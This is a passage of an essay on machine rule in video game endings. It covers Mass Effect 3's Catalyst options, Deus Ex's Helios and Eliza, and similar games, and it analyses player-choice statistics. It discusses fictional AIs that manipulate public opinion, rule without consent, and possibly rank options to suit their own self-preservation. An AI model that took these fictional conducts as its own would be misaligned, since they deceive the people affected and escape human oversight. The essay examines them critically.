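The Catalyst describes Destroy first and argues against it, warning that the blast will kill all synthetics and reminding Shepard, whose body contains implants, that "even you are partly synthetic". Politically, Destroy resembles Tong's plan in *Deus Ex*, because it removes a tool of total power instead of putting someone in charge of it. Tong's plan would sacrifice the world's communications, whereas Destroy sacrifices the geth, if they are still alive. RPG Site's *Mass Effect 3 Endings guide* describes it as a kind of genocide for this reason.

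Refuse is the only ending in which Shepard rejects the Catalyst's right to set the options. In another transcript of *Mass Effect 3*, Shepard claims to be fighting for "the right to choose our own fate" and would rather die free. The Catalyst replies that the cycle continues, and everyone Shepard was fighting for dies. Long afterwards, a time capsule left by Shepard's companion Liara still plays its record of the Reapers and the Crucible. A storyteller from a later people tells a child that this information is the reason they live in peace. The game leaves open how they escaped the Reapers, so they may have used the Crucible, which Shepard refused to do.

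The Catalyst clearly prefers Synthesis to the other options it offers, calling it "the ideal solution" and "the final evolution of all life". Under Control, Shepard would replace the Catalyst, which says it does not look forward to this but would have to accept it.

The player has some reason to be suspicious when the Catalyst, the Reapers' commander, offers peace. It ranks the option in which the Reapers survive without a new master highest and the one that kills it lowest. That order fits its mandate, but it fits self-preservation equally well. Reapers can also gradually take over the minds of people who spend time near them, which the games call indoctrination. According to the Mass Effect Wiki, the Reapers invited human leaders aboard to negotiate peace when they invaded Earth, apparently to indoctrinate them.

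A popular fan theory goes further, claiming that the whole ending takes place in Shepard's indoctrinated mind. Chris Hepler, one of the game's writers, denied this, saying "We weren't that smart," according to GamesRadar's *Mass Effect 3's Indoctrination fan theory is incorrect*. The story also gives good reason to think that the Catalyst is honest, since it tells Shepard how to kill it when it could have left Shepard unconscious on the floor and won the war.

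### Control, merciful or ruthless

Control starts out as a villain's plan, as the merger did in the early drafts of *Deus Ex*. The Illusive Man, the leader of Cerberus, argues for it near the beginning of the game. In the scene transcribed as *ME3 Crucible*, he tells Shepard that "where you see a means to destroy, I see a way to control". Shepard spends most of the game opposing him. The Catalyst then reveals that control was possible, but that the Illusive Man could never have achieved it because the Reapers already controlled him.

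The colours of the endings add to the confusion. *Mass Effect* scores the hero's conduct as Paragon (broadly merciful, marked in blue) or Renegade (ruthless, marked in red). Control is blue and Destroy is red, yet Shepard's decent mentor, Anderson, wanted to destroy the Reapers. PopMatters takes the mismatch as a kind of admission that the morality system can no longer define these characters. It may also make some players reconsider Control if they had dismissed it because of the man who proposed it.

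Control has a strong case based on its immediate results. If all goes well, the only person who dies is Shepard, who has agreed to it. The geth and EDI survive, everyone else's body stays the same, and the Reapers repair the relays. Control could even address the Catalyst's worry, since a fleet that powerful might stop future wars between makers and machines before they spread.

In return, one mind gains the most powerful fleet in the galaxy, to direct "as you see fit", as the Catalyst puts it. In the Extended Cut, that mind narrates the epilogue as Shepard, whose intentions depend on the morality score. A merciful Shepard speaks as a guardian who will protect and serve the galaxy's peoples, and a ruthless one as the strong leader they need. Gamer Guides also lists a neutral version.

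The speeches also change with the fate of the krogan, a warlike species threatened with extinction by an engineered disease called the genophage. During the game, Shepard either helps to cure it or secretly sabotages the cure. If Shepard cured the disease and the more moderate Wrex leads the krogan, the merciful ruler wants to give everyone a voice in their own future, and the ruthless ruler has the fairly similar aim of righting the wrongs of the past and speaking for the weak. The two differ much more if Shepard sabotaged the cure. The merciful ruler will then let the galaxy correct its own mistakes, while the ruthless one will end the bickering of the many.

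People who live under the ruthless Shepard have good reason to worry about that last promise, because Shepard decides whether "bickering" means a border war or an ordinary argument in a parliament. But the merciful Shepard has the same powers, and could take away any voice this ruler gives people. No council or court could object, so the galaxy's only protection is Shepard's character.

In Control, the AI guardian's character depends on a score that has built up over many hours, partly from choices as small as a rude reply. The player can't choose that character at the end, so they might pick Control expecting a kind guardian and learn from the narration that they have appointed a harsher one.

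Shepard may not remain the same person after choosing Control. The Catalyst says that Shepard's thoughts and memories will continue, but "your connection to your kind will be lost". In Deus Ex, Helios wanted to merge with Denton because it lacked human understanding. Control starts with a human and then cuts the connection that presumably supplies this understanding. Some of that connection survives, because the new ruler promises to watch over Shepard's old friends. But the epilogue shows only the start of a reign that might last as long as the Catalyst's, which also began with a job that sounded benevolent.

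### What Synthesis promises and leaves out

Synthesis offers much more than peace. The Catalyst says that organics will gain perfection through technology and that synthetics will finally understand organics. In the Extended Cut's new scenes, according to Siliconera, everyone stops fighting. EDI narrates the epilogue, in which the Reapers help to rebuild and share the knowledge of all the civilisations they hold. EDI thinks that people may one day overcome death. If Shepard made peace on Rannoch, the quarians can live without their sealed suits. Synthesis also cures the genophage if Shepard sabotaged the earlier cure.

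The Catalyst says that Shepard's energy, added to the Crucible's, will create a new framework for life, "a new...DNA". Neither the Catalyst nor the epilogue explains how a burst of energy could rewrite every cell in the galaxy, or what it would do to a machine that has no cells. That gap is perhaps forgivable in a story with faster-than-light travel. The missing link between the physical change and peace is harder to overlook, since humans share nearly all their DNA and have still fought wars throughout their history.

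If Wrex is dead, the krogan are led by the vengeful Wreav, who builds up an army in the other endings once his people are cured. After Synthesis he seems to drop his plans for revenge, and the krogan rebuild. Perhaps he understands his old enemies better, but Synthesis may instead have changed what he wants. If it did, the happiness in the epilogue is poor evidence that people benefited, because the process would also have removed their objections.

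The epilogue also doesn't explain why the original problem would not return. Somebody could presumably still build an AI with no organic part, and by the Catalyst's reasoning it would one day surpass its makers too. The Reapers keep their strength, and the Catalyst does not mention giving up command of them. They help of their own accord, so nobody could make them continue.

The Catalyst is oddly careful about consent. It says that Synthesis cannot be forced, and that it tried something similar before but failed because organics were not ready. Then it tells Shepard, "You are ready." "You" could mean Shepard, who already has implants, or all organic life. If it means only Shepard, that is a reason to change Shepard, but not everyone else. If it means everyone, the Catalyst does not say how it knows, and it has asked only Shepard.

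### What the Extended Cut changed

Players in March 2012 saw very little of this. After the choice, a wave of coloured energy spread through the relays and destroyed them, and Shepard's ship crashed on an unknown planet. The game had no speeches about the future and no Refuse option. After protests, BioWare announced the Extended Cut, and the series' executive producer, Casey Hudson, promised "more context and clarity" in a statement that TechPowerUp reposted.

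The Extended Cut kept the three original options and added a fourth, Refuse, along with more questions for the player to ask the Catalyst and a narrated series of pictures after each ending. It also made the damage to the relays repairable, which matters to the choice. If the relays were gone for good, most societies would lose contact with one another, and galactic civilisation would break up whichever option the player chose. Because they can be rebuilt, the endings differ mainly in who or what oversees the recovery.

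The new scenes made the options clearer but also more comfortable. Kotaku's Kenneth Shepard admired the original for leaving players to justify the decision for themselves, and he complains that the Extended Cut shows everything turning out happily whatever they choose. His complaint fits the better versions of the endings, but not Refuse or a badly prepared Destroy. The choice of narrators helps make Control and Synthesis seem happy. The new ruler describes Control, EDI describes Synthesis, from which she has gained a great deal, and players never hear from anyone who dislikes living under either.

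### How military strength limits the choice

Not every player receives every offer. During the game Shepard collects war assets, such as fleets, scientists and rescued allies, which add up to a score called Total Military Strength. In 2012 the game multiplied this total by a readiness percentage to produce Effective Military Strength. At 50% readiness, a total of 5,000 counted as 2,500. Players could raise the percentage through multiplayer matches and other activities outside the main story. The 2021 remaster, *Mass Effect Legendary Edition*, has no multiplayer and uses the total alone. RPG Site gives these minimum scores:

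| What the score unlocks | Original 2012 release (effective strength) | Extended Cut (effective strength) | 2021 remaster (total strength) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A choice between Destroy and Control | Just over 1,750 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Little damage from either | 2,650 | 2,650 | 5,200 |
| Synthesis | 2,800 | 2,800 | 6,200 |
| A chance that Shepard survives Destroy | 4,000 | 3,100 | 7,400 |

Guides disagree on some thresholds. GamesRadar's *Mass Effect 3 endings and how to get the best ending* gives 1,750 and 2,800 as totals, but these match the effective scores of 2012, so RPG Site's separate figures for the remaster are probably more reliable. The remaster's thresholds are also less demanding than they look, because at 50% readiness the Extended Cut's effective scores of 1,600 and 2,800 already required totals of 3,200 and 5,600. Even so, PC Gamer's *How to get every possible ending in the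 Mass Effect trilogy* advises players to complete nearly every available objective for the best result.

At the lowest scores, the game offers either Destroy or Control, depending on a decision in *Mass Effect 2* about an enemy base where the Reapers' servants were turning captured humans into a new Reaper. Players who destroyed the base get Destroy, and those who kept it get Control. In the 2012 game, according to Gamepressure's *Mass Effect 3*, the Catalyst doesn't mention Synthesis to anyone with a score below 2,800. So some players who ended with Control had no alternative except refusal, and others were never told about Synthesis.

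The score also changes what the options do. If it is low, the Catalyst warns that few organic beings will survive the blast from Destroy. If it is high, the Catalyst says that survivors should have little difficulty repairing their technology. In the Extended Cut, at scores between 2,350 and 2,649, only one of the two basic options spares the galaxy serious damage, and the player's earlier decision about the base again determines which. A player with a score in that range who kept the base has a strong reason to choose Control, regardless of their views on government by a machine.

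Synthesis needs a higher score than the basic forms of Destroy and Control. Games usually reward extra work with something better, so this probably encourages players to see Synthesis as the best ending. But only Destroy can include the short scene that suggests Shepard has survived, and that scene needs an even higher score than Synthesis.

### What the writers said

Hepler also wrote EDI, and TheGamer describes him as the project's "loremaster". He told the site in a 2021 interview that each of the three main options has a moral flaw and that none would suit every player. In his view, Destroy might leave the conflict between makers and machines unsettled, and Control rewards the Reapers. Synthesis sounds like permanent peace, he said, but it "basically violates the entire galaxy's bodily autonomy without consent".

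If the writers meant the three options to be balanced, they only partly succeeded. Hepler's objection to Synthesis is at least as serious as his objections to the other two, yet the Catalyst recommends Synthesis, and the epilogue for that ending shows nobody who minds. Shepard can protest that the decision is too big to make for everyone, but players otherwise have to find the flaw themselves.

Hepler was speaking nine years later, and he was not in charge of the story. By his account, the lead writer, lead gameplay designer and executive producer all embraced an ending that relied on "space magic" and wanted a big decision that affected the whole galaxy. That suggests they sought scale and drama at least as much as a fair debate about power. But Patrick Moran, a senior gameplay designer, said he emailed a challenge to the ending and received no reply. The writer Jay Turner was content at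 first, but became upset when he replayed the game and felt that his decisions had changed little except the colour of the explosions.

The Catalyst's argument may also have been a late addition to the series. Neil Pollner, a senior writer, told TheGamer that, as far as he knew, the team did not settle on a vision for the ending early. PC Gamer's *Mass Effect 3* describes a different motive for the Reapers that Drew Karpyshyn, lead writer of the first two games, had considered. In his unfinished version, they might have kept wiping out organic life to stop it from damaging space-time with dark energy, rather than because machines rebel against their makers. This probably helps explain why the geth and EDI fit the Catalyst's theory so badly.

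RPG Site found a hint in the first teaser for the next *Mass Effect* game about which ending might be the true one. Liara, whose species lives for centuries, looks older but not visibly part-synthetic, and no Reapers guard the skies. That would fit Destroy better than Control or Synthesis, but the teaser does little to commit the studio to that ending.

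## How do other games change the terms of machine rule?

Ion Storm soon had to say which ending of *Deus Ex* really happened, because it released a sequel, *Deus Ex: Invisible War*, in 2003. BioWare never had to do this for *Mass Effect 3*. In the sequel, JC Denton, now merged with Helios, offers the player a new option, which is to link everyone's minds to the machine so that government follows what all people want. Other games keep a machine at the centre of government but change who commands it, or whether anyone can take its power away.

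### What became of the first three endings

Ion Storm used all three endings of Deus Ex as the basis for its sequel. If the studio had chosen one as the true ending, most players would have learned that their decision had not counted. According to the sequel's official guide, quoted on the Deus Ex Wiki, Denton destroyed the telecommunications network, merged with Helios and meant to rebuild society with the Illuminati. Harvey Smith, who directed the sequel, thought this combination was more interesting than any single ending.

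None of the three plans works. War and economic depression follow, known as the Collapse. Tracer Tong had hoped for self-governing city-states, but according to PC Gamer, aggressive corporations step in instead, protecting civilised society in enclaves while the poor live in slums just outside. The Illuminati lose their hold over nations and have to rebuild it. By 2072, when the sequel begins, they secretly control both the World Trade Organization (WTO), which runs the enclaves, and the Order, a worldwide religion that claims to oppose the WTO.

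The merger goes wrong too, and Denton and Helios fall into a state like a coma. SF Encyclopedia's *Deus Ex* attributes the Collapse to the failed merger, but the Deus Ex Wiki attributes it to the destruction of the network, which was Tong's idea. If the wiki is right, Helios never had the chance to govern, and we can learn very little from the Collapse about how well it would have done. The failed merger does show that a merged ruler can break down with nobody in a position to take over, a risk the first game leaves out.

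The repair takes 20 years and a lot of deception. The Cutting Room Floor's *Notes:Deus Ex* reproduces an early script of the sequel, which differs in places from the finished game. In it, Denton recalls having been incomplete and fragmented, and his brother Paul nearly died when a treatment went wrong. ApostleCorp, the organisation the brothers founded, experimented on trainees at its schools who thought they were preparing for jobs in corporate security. One of them is the player's character, Alex D, another Denton clone. When Alex finds a laboratory from which researchers have been watching the trainees' living quarters, the director calls it standard procedure.

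The experiment succeeds. People in this world enhance their bodies with biomods made of microscopic machines, but according to the script, only one person in twenty can tolerate the ordinary kind. Alex's kind seems able to adapt any body. It completes Denton's merger with Helios and wakes him up, and it could also connect everyone else to the machine. Denton's plan to give everybody an equal say therefore depends on secret experiments on people who were given no choice.

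### Helios as a democracy

In a conversation quoted in Lumen Ludorum's *The end of the world as we know it* (2009), Denton repeats Helios's complaint from the first game about checks and balances, but he wants to improve ambitious people, whereas Helios wanted a machine to govern them. He thinks people would need a very different kind of government if they were all equal in body and mind and started with lucid, knowledgeable and emotionally sound minds.

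In the early script, Helios would make the laws, carry them out and judge cases for the whole world. People would have terminals at home that worked as advanced voting booths, and Helios would process their opinions on major laws daily or more often. The finished game goes further, because the biomods give Helios access to all human thought.

This offer differs from the dictatorship Helios offered in *Deus Ex* because everyone, rather than one man, supplies the human understanding. Someone who believes in justification by procedure has much more reason to take it seriously, since it gives each person equal weight and consults them far more often than elections do. Helios could ask people about each law separately, whereas an ordinary voter chooses between a few parties every few years and may dislike half of what the winner does.

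Denton also promises to end what he calls rule by generalities. Laws have to treat people as members of groups, because no legislature can know everyone. A speed limit applies to both a reckless driver and a father rushing his injured child to hospital. A court can distinguish between them only afterward, whereas Helios would already know the difference. In the script, Denton borrows this idea from Alexis de Tocqueville, the French observer of early American democracy, who wrote that an all-knowing God would not need general ideas.

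Denton leaves out an advantage of general laws. People can read them in advance and see whether a neighbour who did the same thing was treated the same way. If Helios punishes one driver and excuses another for reasons only Helios can see, neither driver can check whether the decisions were fair.

It also isn't clear that there is always a fact about what all people want. Suppose three citizens have to choose between a hospital, a school and a railway:

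| Citizen | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Hospital | School | Railway |
| Ben | School | Railway | Hospital |
| Carla | Railway | Hospital | School |

Two of the three prefer the hospital to the school, two prefer the school to the railway, and two prefer the railway to the hospital. Whatever Helios builds, a majority would prefer something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century, and reading people's minds does not remove it, because the example already assumes that Helios knows everyone's ranking perfectly. Helios could also consider how strongly each person feels, but it would need a way to compare Ana's feelings with Ben's. Somebody has to choose that method, and Denton never suggests that the public would.

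Another difficulty is that people want things they have decided not to have. A man who is giving up drinking may want a drink all evening and still vote to close the bar next door. His vote is a decision he can take responsibility for. If Helios reads his thoughts instead, it has to decide whether his craving or his resolution reflects what he really wants. The terminals in the early script are better here, because a person at a voting booth at least chooses what to tell the government.

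### What it costs in privacy and dissent

In the script, Alex raises most of the obvious objections, and Denton handles them badly. When Alex calls the plan enlightened despotism, Denton replies that all governments have power. When Alex asks about people who don't want anyone looking into their minds, Denton says that on reflection Alex will see the arrangement is for the best. Alex points out that this doesn't answer the question, but Denton insists that it does and goes back to Tocqueville.

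Democracies use secret ballots so that nobody can punish or bribe a voter. Under Denton's plan, the government itself would know how everyone voted and what they thought about before voting. People who want to oppose a government usually need to talk to each other before it finds out, and under Helios they could not even form the intention privately. Helios might never abuse this knowledge, but its subjects would have to rely on its good character, as they did in the first game.

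Denton is just as vague about resistance. Alex asks what will happen if some of the world's ten billion people refuse to submit to a piece of software, and he answers that they will recognise true equality. He has no plan for what to do if that prediction is wrong. His wish for emotionally sound minds makes this more worrying, because a government that defines soundness can treat opposition as a symptom. If it can also alter minds, the plan could remove people's objections by changing the people themselves, as Synthesis could in *Mass Effect 3*.

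Denton's best reply concerns fairness. When Alex asks whether controlling emotions with something like antidepressants is freedom, Denton asks whether it is freedom when one child is born into poverty and another gets the best education, genetic enhancement and biomods that money can buy. This is a good point, because chance and wealth already shape people's minds without their permission, so leaving everything alone is not neutral. Lumen Ludorum finds Denton's argument persuasive, and suggests that the political philosopher John Rawls would be ecstatic about a machine that could remove the last barriers to equal opportunity.

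Rawls probably wouldn't have accepted Denton's argument for connecting everyone to Helios. He wanted fair opportunities for people with similar talents and motivation, which does not require giving everyone an equal mind. He also ranked basic liberties, including freedom of thought, above equality of opportunity. Denton's argument supports better schools and free access to biomods for those who want them, but not connecting everyone to Helios, since a poor child could have the enhancement without the link.

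Privacy is already scarce in the world Denton wants to replace. In the enclaves, customers confide in friendly AI copies of a pop star, NG Resonance. In the early script, a lonely man asks one of them whether the real singer sees these conversations, and the copy assures him that she loves hearing from her fans. According to *Deus Ex*, a volunteer-written guide to the sequel's characters, if Alex mentions an illegal trader to one of the copies, the WTO raids the club and kills the trader. So a player who rejects Helios to protect privacy cannot protect it by siding with the people who run the WTO.

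The game also contains a warning about joining a collective mind. The Omar are a black-market network of cyborgs who share a mind. Alex's fellow trainee Leo signs up for their upgrades but loses his nerve before they alter his brain. According to TV Tropes' page on the sequel, *Deus Ex*, they calmly tell him that he has made his choice and that they will wait until he falls asleep. In the script, Alex asks whether Denton wants to make everyone like the Omar. Denton denies it, saying that people would only use terminals and otherwise live as usual. The direct link in the finished game makes that answer harder to believe. Leo at least agreed at first, but only Alex has any part in the decision to connect the world.

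### The rival endings

The finale takes place on Liberty Island, where an old communications node can be used to spread Denton's biomods around the world or to help one of his rivals. Like *Deus Ex*, the game leaves the decision until the last level, and Alex can join a faction after fighting it for most of the story. To side with Denton, the player talks to him by the statue and uses a machine that GameBanshee calls the Helios Uplink.

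The Illuminati want to restore the old order and run it in secret. Their leaders, Chad Dumier and Nicolette DuClare, fought the establishment as rebels in the first game. In the early script, Dumier argues that the average citizen in a society of billions is never free, because one person is so small compared with the government. DuClare says they plan to give people "a sense of freedom" and a prosperous world, and thinks history offers little better. She justifies their rule by its results and has low expectations, which is at least more honest than Denton's promise of perfection. The ending shows a rebuilt economy under close surveillance. Lumen Ludorum notes that somebody or something called Ophelia secretly runs it, so the supposedly human alternative may depend on a machine too.

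The Knights Templar, who destroyed Chicago at the start of the game, want to purge humanity of biomods. If they win, their leader promises more purges while crowds cheer and bodies hang in the background. The last option is to kill every faction's leader, which Leo recommends, disgusted with biomods after his own experience. Lumen Ludorum lists this as an ending called Freedom, in which everyone regains the power to shape their own life, and lists an Omar victory separately. Other accounts treat them as one ending, in which killing the leaders leads to about 200 years of war and only the Omar are left on a ruined planet.

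The Helios ending looks far better than any of these. Lumen Ludorum describes it as a communal paradise in which a linked humanity remains human. TV Tropes credits it with world peace, universal prosperity and perfect health, but calls it the "good"(ish) ending. PC Gamer calls the plan wildly idealistic, but reads the closing scene as a perfect society "with no drawbacks" and concludes that the developers approved of it.

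PC Gamer seems to be right about which side the game favors. Two of the alternatives are horrifying, and the third restores a conspiracy that has deceived everyone for the whole game. As in *Deus Ex*, no ending brings back ordinary elected government. Rejecting all the factions, which should be the natural choice for a player who thinks Alex has no right to decide, leads to one of the worst outcomes.

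The closing scene also leaves open whether Helios keeps its promise. According to TV Tropes, players still argue about whether Helios delivers a true democracy or takes total control. Dumier warns Alex that Helios erased Denton long ago and now uses his brain as a processor. Dialogue elsewhere in the game proves him wrong, but players cannot hear it while pursuing the Helios ending, so they must accept the offer without the best evidence that Denton still exists.

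### An AI that leaves the decision to a human

*Deus Ex: Human Revolution* (2011), a prequel by the studio Eidos-Montréal, does not offer machine rule at all. Its hero, Adam Jensen, is head of security at a company that makes mechanical augmentations such as artificial limbs. At the end, a signal has driven millions of augmented people mad. Jensen stops it at Panchaea, a vast installation in the ocean, and then speaks to Eliza Cassan, a self-aware AI who has been shaping the world's news. Munkittrick (2011), in *The Human Future Remains Unchosen*, writes that she "tells the public what its opinion is". Eliza now asks Jensen which future is best and offers him a choice of four:

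- expose the conspiracy behind the misuse of augmentation, which would cripple the technology's progress;
- promote augmentation and remove the watchdogs that restrain it;
- hide the conspiracy but support the watchdogs, which would slow progress to a crawl;
- destroy the installation and himself, so that nobody chooses.

In *Deus Ex*, the AI Helios asks JC Denton to help it govern. Eliza Cassan, the AI newsreader in *Deus Ex: Human Revolution*, has enormous influence but leaves the choice of ending to Adam Jensen. None of his options makes her the ruler, and existing governments and companies stay in place. However, the public can't remove her because it doesn't know what she does, and nobody asks it which version of events it wants.

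Eliza's power also threatens consent, a common test of a government's legitimacy. If a government is entitled to rule because people agreed to it, the agreement has to be their own. An AI that can decide what everyone believes could manufacture agreement, and a ruler with its help could win every election even if the votes were counted honestly. Helios might be easier to oppose than Eliza, because people would at least know who was governing them.

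The later story suggests that Eliza's influence has limits. Mary DeMarle, the lead writer, explained in PC Gamer's *Deus Ex writer* that the next game, *Mankind Divided*, does not establish which option Jensen chose. Only Jensen, Eliza and the player know. Jensen decided what the world was told, but people were too shocked by the deaths to listen, and by the time they were ready, the message had to compete with false reports and rumours. This explanation protects every player's choice, but it also makes that choice much less important than it seemed.

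DeMarle said that the team had wanted players to work for their chosen ending instead of pressing a button, but lacked the time. In *The Scripted Sequence*, Woods defends the button-press ending as the close of a debate, where players say what they think rather than what they will do. That makes it a purer test of opinion than the finale of *Deus Ex*, where one route is easier than the others. It also makes it easier to choose casually, and Gamepressure's *Deus Ex Human Revolution* advises players to save the game after Eliza's speech so that they can watch every ending.

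### Changing one condition at a time

Three games outside the series each change one term of the Helios offer. In *Fallout: New Vegas* (2010), the autocrat is human. In the strategy game *Stellaris*, the player can be the machine. In *Sid Meier's Alpha Centauri* (1999), also a strategy game, a computer-run society is a policy that a leader can reverse.

| Game | Who rules | Can anyone remove the ruler? | Are the ruled asked? |
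|---|---|---|---|
| *Invisible War*, Helios ending | Denton and Helios, using everyone's thoughts | The game shows no way to do it | Constantly about laws, but never about the system itself |
| *Fallout: New Vegas*, Mr House's ending | One man with a robot army | The player can, before the ending | No |
| *Stellaris*, as a Rogue Servitor | A machine intelligence played by the player | Not by election, though a rival can conquer it | No |
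| *Alpha Centauri*, Cybernetic society | A faction leader who relies on computers | The leader can drop the policy | No |

*New Vegas* takes place around Las Vegas two centuries after a nuclear war. Robert House, a businessman from before the war, survives inside a life-support chamber and governs the city's casino district through robots. His mind is entirely human, so this isn't strictly machine rule, but the argument for his rule is very similar to the one for Helios. He wants to be an autocrat, blames democracies for the ruined world outside, and promises that under him humanity will reach orbit within 50 years and send out colony ships within 100.

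Mr. House rules the city in Fallout: New Vegas through his machines, and the player can support him, kill him or cut him off from them. The alternatives include an elected republic that is overstretched and often corrupt, and that wants to annex the city without asking the locals. A player who chooses House over the republic therefore prefers a capable autocrat to an actual, flawed democracy, a choice the Helios ending of Deus Ex doesn't offer. But because House is human, the choice is more about autocracy than AI. The player can also take the city with the help of Yes Man, a reprogrammed robot who has to obey anyone who gives him orders, which makes him both an excellent servant and a frightening one.

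The 2017 *Stellaris* expansion *Synthetic Dawn* lets the player take the role of the ruling machines. The player can run a civilisation of Rogue Servitors, machines that were built to serve a living species and ended up taking charge of it. The game calls the people in their care "bio-trophies" and their standard of living "Mandatory Pampering". They have comfortable lives, no work and no part in government. Keeping them gives the player's civilisation a useful resource, so the player benefits from having more of them and can acquire more by conquering other species.

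The main objection to the arrangement is in the name of that living standard, since nobody can decline to be pampered. But the player sees it from the ruler's side, as a set of numbers to improve, and the trophies have no elections through which to object. Someone who enjoys playing as a Rogue Servitor has agreed to rule, which is very different from agreeing to be one of the trophies. Strategy players also run cruel empires to see how they work.

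In *Alpha Centauri*, the player leads a faction settling a distant planet and chooses that faction's political system, economy and values from a menu. Late in the game, the menu adds a Cybernetic society. It raises the faction's ratings for efficiency, research and relations with the planet's ecology by two points each, but lowers by three its police rating, which measures how well the government can suppress unrest. Relying on computers therefore weakens the government against its own people, the opposite of what a critic of Helios would expect.

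The leader can also pay to change the policy later. That makes this the least alarming of these arrangements, but it means the computers only administer the society while the leader keeps final power. The expansion *Alien Crossfire* comes closer to the Helios offer with the Cybernetic Consciousness, a faction led by a woman merged with an AI. Her faction can adopt the Cybernetic society without the police penalty.

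## Which endings did players choose?

In November 2021, BioWare published figures showing how players of *Mass Effect 3* divided among its endings. They cover that year's remaster, *Mass Effect Legendary Edition*. The studio released them for N7 Day, its annual celebration of the series, and BioWare's *Happy N7 Day 2021!* (2021) presents them in a picture alongside many other statistics. Dygas (2021), in *Player Choices in Mass Effect*, lists all four shares:

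| Ending | Share |
|---|---|
| Destroy | 45% |
| Synthesis | 30% |
| Control | 17% |
| Refuse | 8% |

BioWare had released player data twice before, but neither release covered the endings. Petitte's *Mass Effect 3 by the numbers* and The Escapist reported on the first, a 2013 graphic about the original game. The first statistics for the remaster followed on 27 July 2021, according to Windows Central's *The Mass Effect Legendary Edition stats prove gamers are softies at heart* (2021), and Kotaku Australia noted that they omitted the "notorious ending choice". There is therefore no public record of which endings players chose in March 2012, before the Extended Cut added Refuse, and newer figures are unlikely because BioWare has closed.

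### How many players accepted machine rule?

Destroy came first, but without a majority, although Push Square told its readers that "most players" had chosen it. How many players accepted machine rule depends on which endings count:

| Endings counted as machine rule | Share of all endings | Share if Refuse is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Control only | 17% | 18% |
| Control and Synthesis | 47% | 51% |

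About one in six players chose Control, the clearer case of an AI-governed ending. Synthesis is doubtful because it leaves no declared ruler, although a player who picks it lets a machine's plan reshape everyone. If Synthesis counts, the two endings total 47%, two points more than Destroy. BioWare rounded its figures to whole numbers, so the true gap could be as small as half a point.

Which side appears to have won depends on how the 8% of players who chose Refuse are counted. Refuse leaves the Catalyst in power, but as a statement of opinion it should be grouped with Destroy, and together they have 53%. Without Refuse, Destroy has about 49%, Synthesis 33% and Control 18%, so Synthesis and Control together have a bare majority.

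### Players or playthroughs

BioWare did not say how many people its figures covered, or whether they counted players or playthroughs. AIPT (2021), describing the same picture, wrote that 45% "of players" chose Destroy but 8% "of playthroughs" ended in Refuse. Kotaku Australia had already noted this problem in the July figures, which did not separate newcomers from people who had finished the trilogy a dozen times. BioWare also did not explain whether several playthroughs on one account counted separately.

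The difference could be large if many players reloaded to watch other endings. Suppose 100 people all prefer Destroy, and 40 of them go back to see the other three endings. If BioWare counted every ending each player reached, it would record 220 endings. Destroy would make up 45% of them and Control 18%, very close to the real figures, even though nobody preferred Control.

This can't be the whole explanation, since in the example Synthesis and Refuse would also have 18% each. People who watched all four endings add equally to each share, so they can account for at most 8 points of any ending's share, which is all Refuse got. Subtracting 8 points from each ending leaves Destroy with 54% of the remainder, Synthesis with 32% and Control with 13%. People who watched only the other three endings could have distorted the figures more. Neither group changes the order of those three, so repeat viewing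 is a better reason to doubt the sizes of the shares than their order.

It's hard to tell how common repeat play is. Epic Games Store's *Mass Effect™ 3 N7 Digital Deluxe Edition* shows that 9% of the original game's players there have an achievement for finishing it twice, or once with a save from *Mass Effect 2*. That share includes players who never finished, so the share among finishers must be higher.

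Many players never reach the choice. In August 2012, five months after release, 42% of players had finished *Mass Effect 3*, compared with 56% for *Mass Effect 2*, according to IBTimes UK's *Mass Effect 3 Endings Completed by Only 42% of Players, Says BioWare*. The article quotes a forum user who tried to kill the Catalyst, failed the mission and then watched the endings on YouTube. That user would probably not be counted in figures for which ending players chose.

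### Other reasons to pick an ending

Some players could not choose Synthesis because the game makes it available only to those with enough military strength. BioWare has not said how many finishers this affected. If it was one in five, a 30% share for Synthesis among all finishers would be 37.5% among those who could pick it. On the Epic store, only 15% of the original game's players have the achievement for delivering most of the war assets to the final battle. Synthesis may not require that many, and the remaster works differently, so the 15% is only weak evidence that some players lacked the full set of options.

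Destroy is the only ending that Shepard may survive, so a player could find Control an acceptable way to run the galaxy and still choose Destroy to keep Shepard alive. No published survey separates these players from those who objected to an AI in charge.

Some players may have chosen Refuse by accident. Shooting at the Catalyst selects it, and a player who fires out of anger or curiosity may not realise that this counts as a choice. Refuse's share is so small that even a few such players would noticeably affect it.

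Players of the remaster had also had nine years to hear about the endings. Veterans could start the first game knowing which one to aim for, and newcomers could look up a guide. Some of the advice was partisan. In the Kotaku article *Mass Effect*, Kenneth Shepard (2026) describes years of fans telling BioWare to make Destroy the official ending and move on. BioWare did not want to do this in the sequel it was developing when it closed. Catherynne M. Valente, a novelist who wrote for that sequel, told fans that "I feel as strongly about Synthesis as others do about Destroy". In BioWare's percentages, her choice counts the same as one made by picking a colour at random.

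### Why the other choices were so lopsided

Players agreed much more about most of the trilogy's other big decisions. These are the results for the krogan genophage and for the war between the quarians and the geth:

| Decision in *Mass Effect 3* | Original game (2013 release) | Remaster (July 2021 release) |
|---|---|---|
| Cured the genophage | 92% | 96% |
| Made peace between the geth and the quarians | 36% | 80% |
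| Sided with the geth | 37% | 11% |
| Sided with the quarians | 27% | 8% |

Kotaku Australia also reports that 94% of the remaster's players kept the krogan Wrex alive in the first game and that 93% spared the rachni queen, whose death would have doomed her species. In both cases one option is plainly kinder, and nearly everyone chose it. No ending attracted even half of players. The endings are more comparable to decisions in which somebody must lose. In those, 69% saved the galaxy's ruling Council at a cost to the human fleet, and 60% chose Ashley over Kaidan when only one of the two companions could live. The endings probably divided players because each sacrifices something, so none was obviously the decent choice.

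Lopsided results don't always show agreement, though, because people often take whatever the game makes easy. Dygas notes with surprise that 97% of players took on the reporter Diana Allers, more than recruited the very popular Garrus. Yet one Push Square reader wished to be among the 3% who had turned her away. Another reader pointed out that companions' loyalty figures in *Mass Effect 2* mostly track how hard it is to keep each one loyal.

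The share of players choosing peace rose from 36% to 80% in eight years, probably because more of them had the option. Peace depends on preparation in the earlier games, and many players of the original had started with the third. In 2013, 64% of the original's players never met Wrex in *Mass Effect 3*, and The Escapist thought the most likely reason was that they had no earlier save to import. The remaster sells all three games together, and Dygas reports that 65% of its players carried their saves forward. The share for Synthesis may also depend on how many players had unlocked it.

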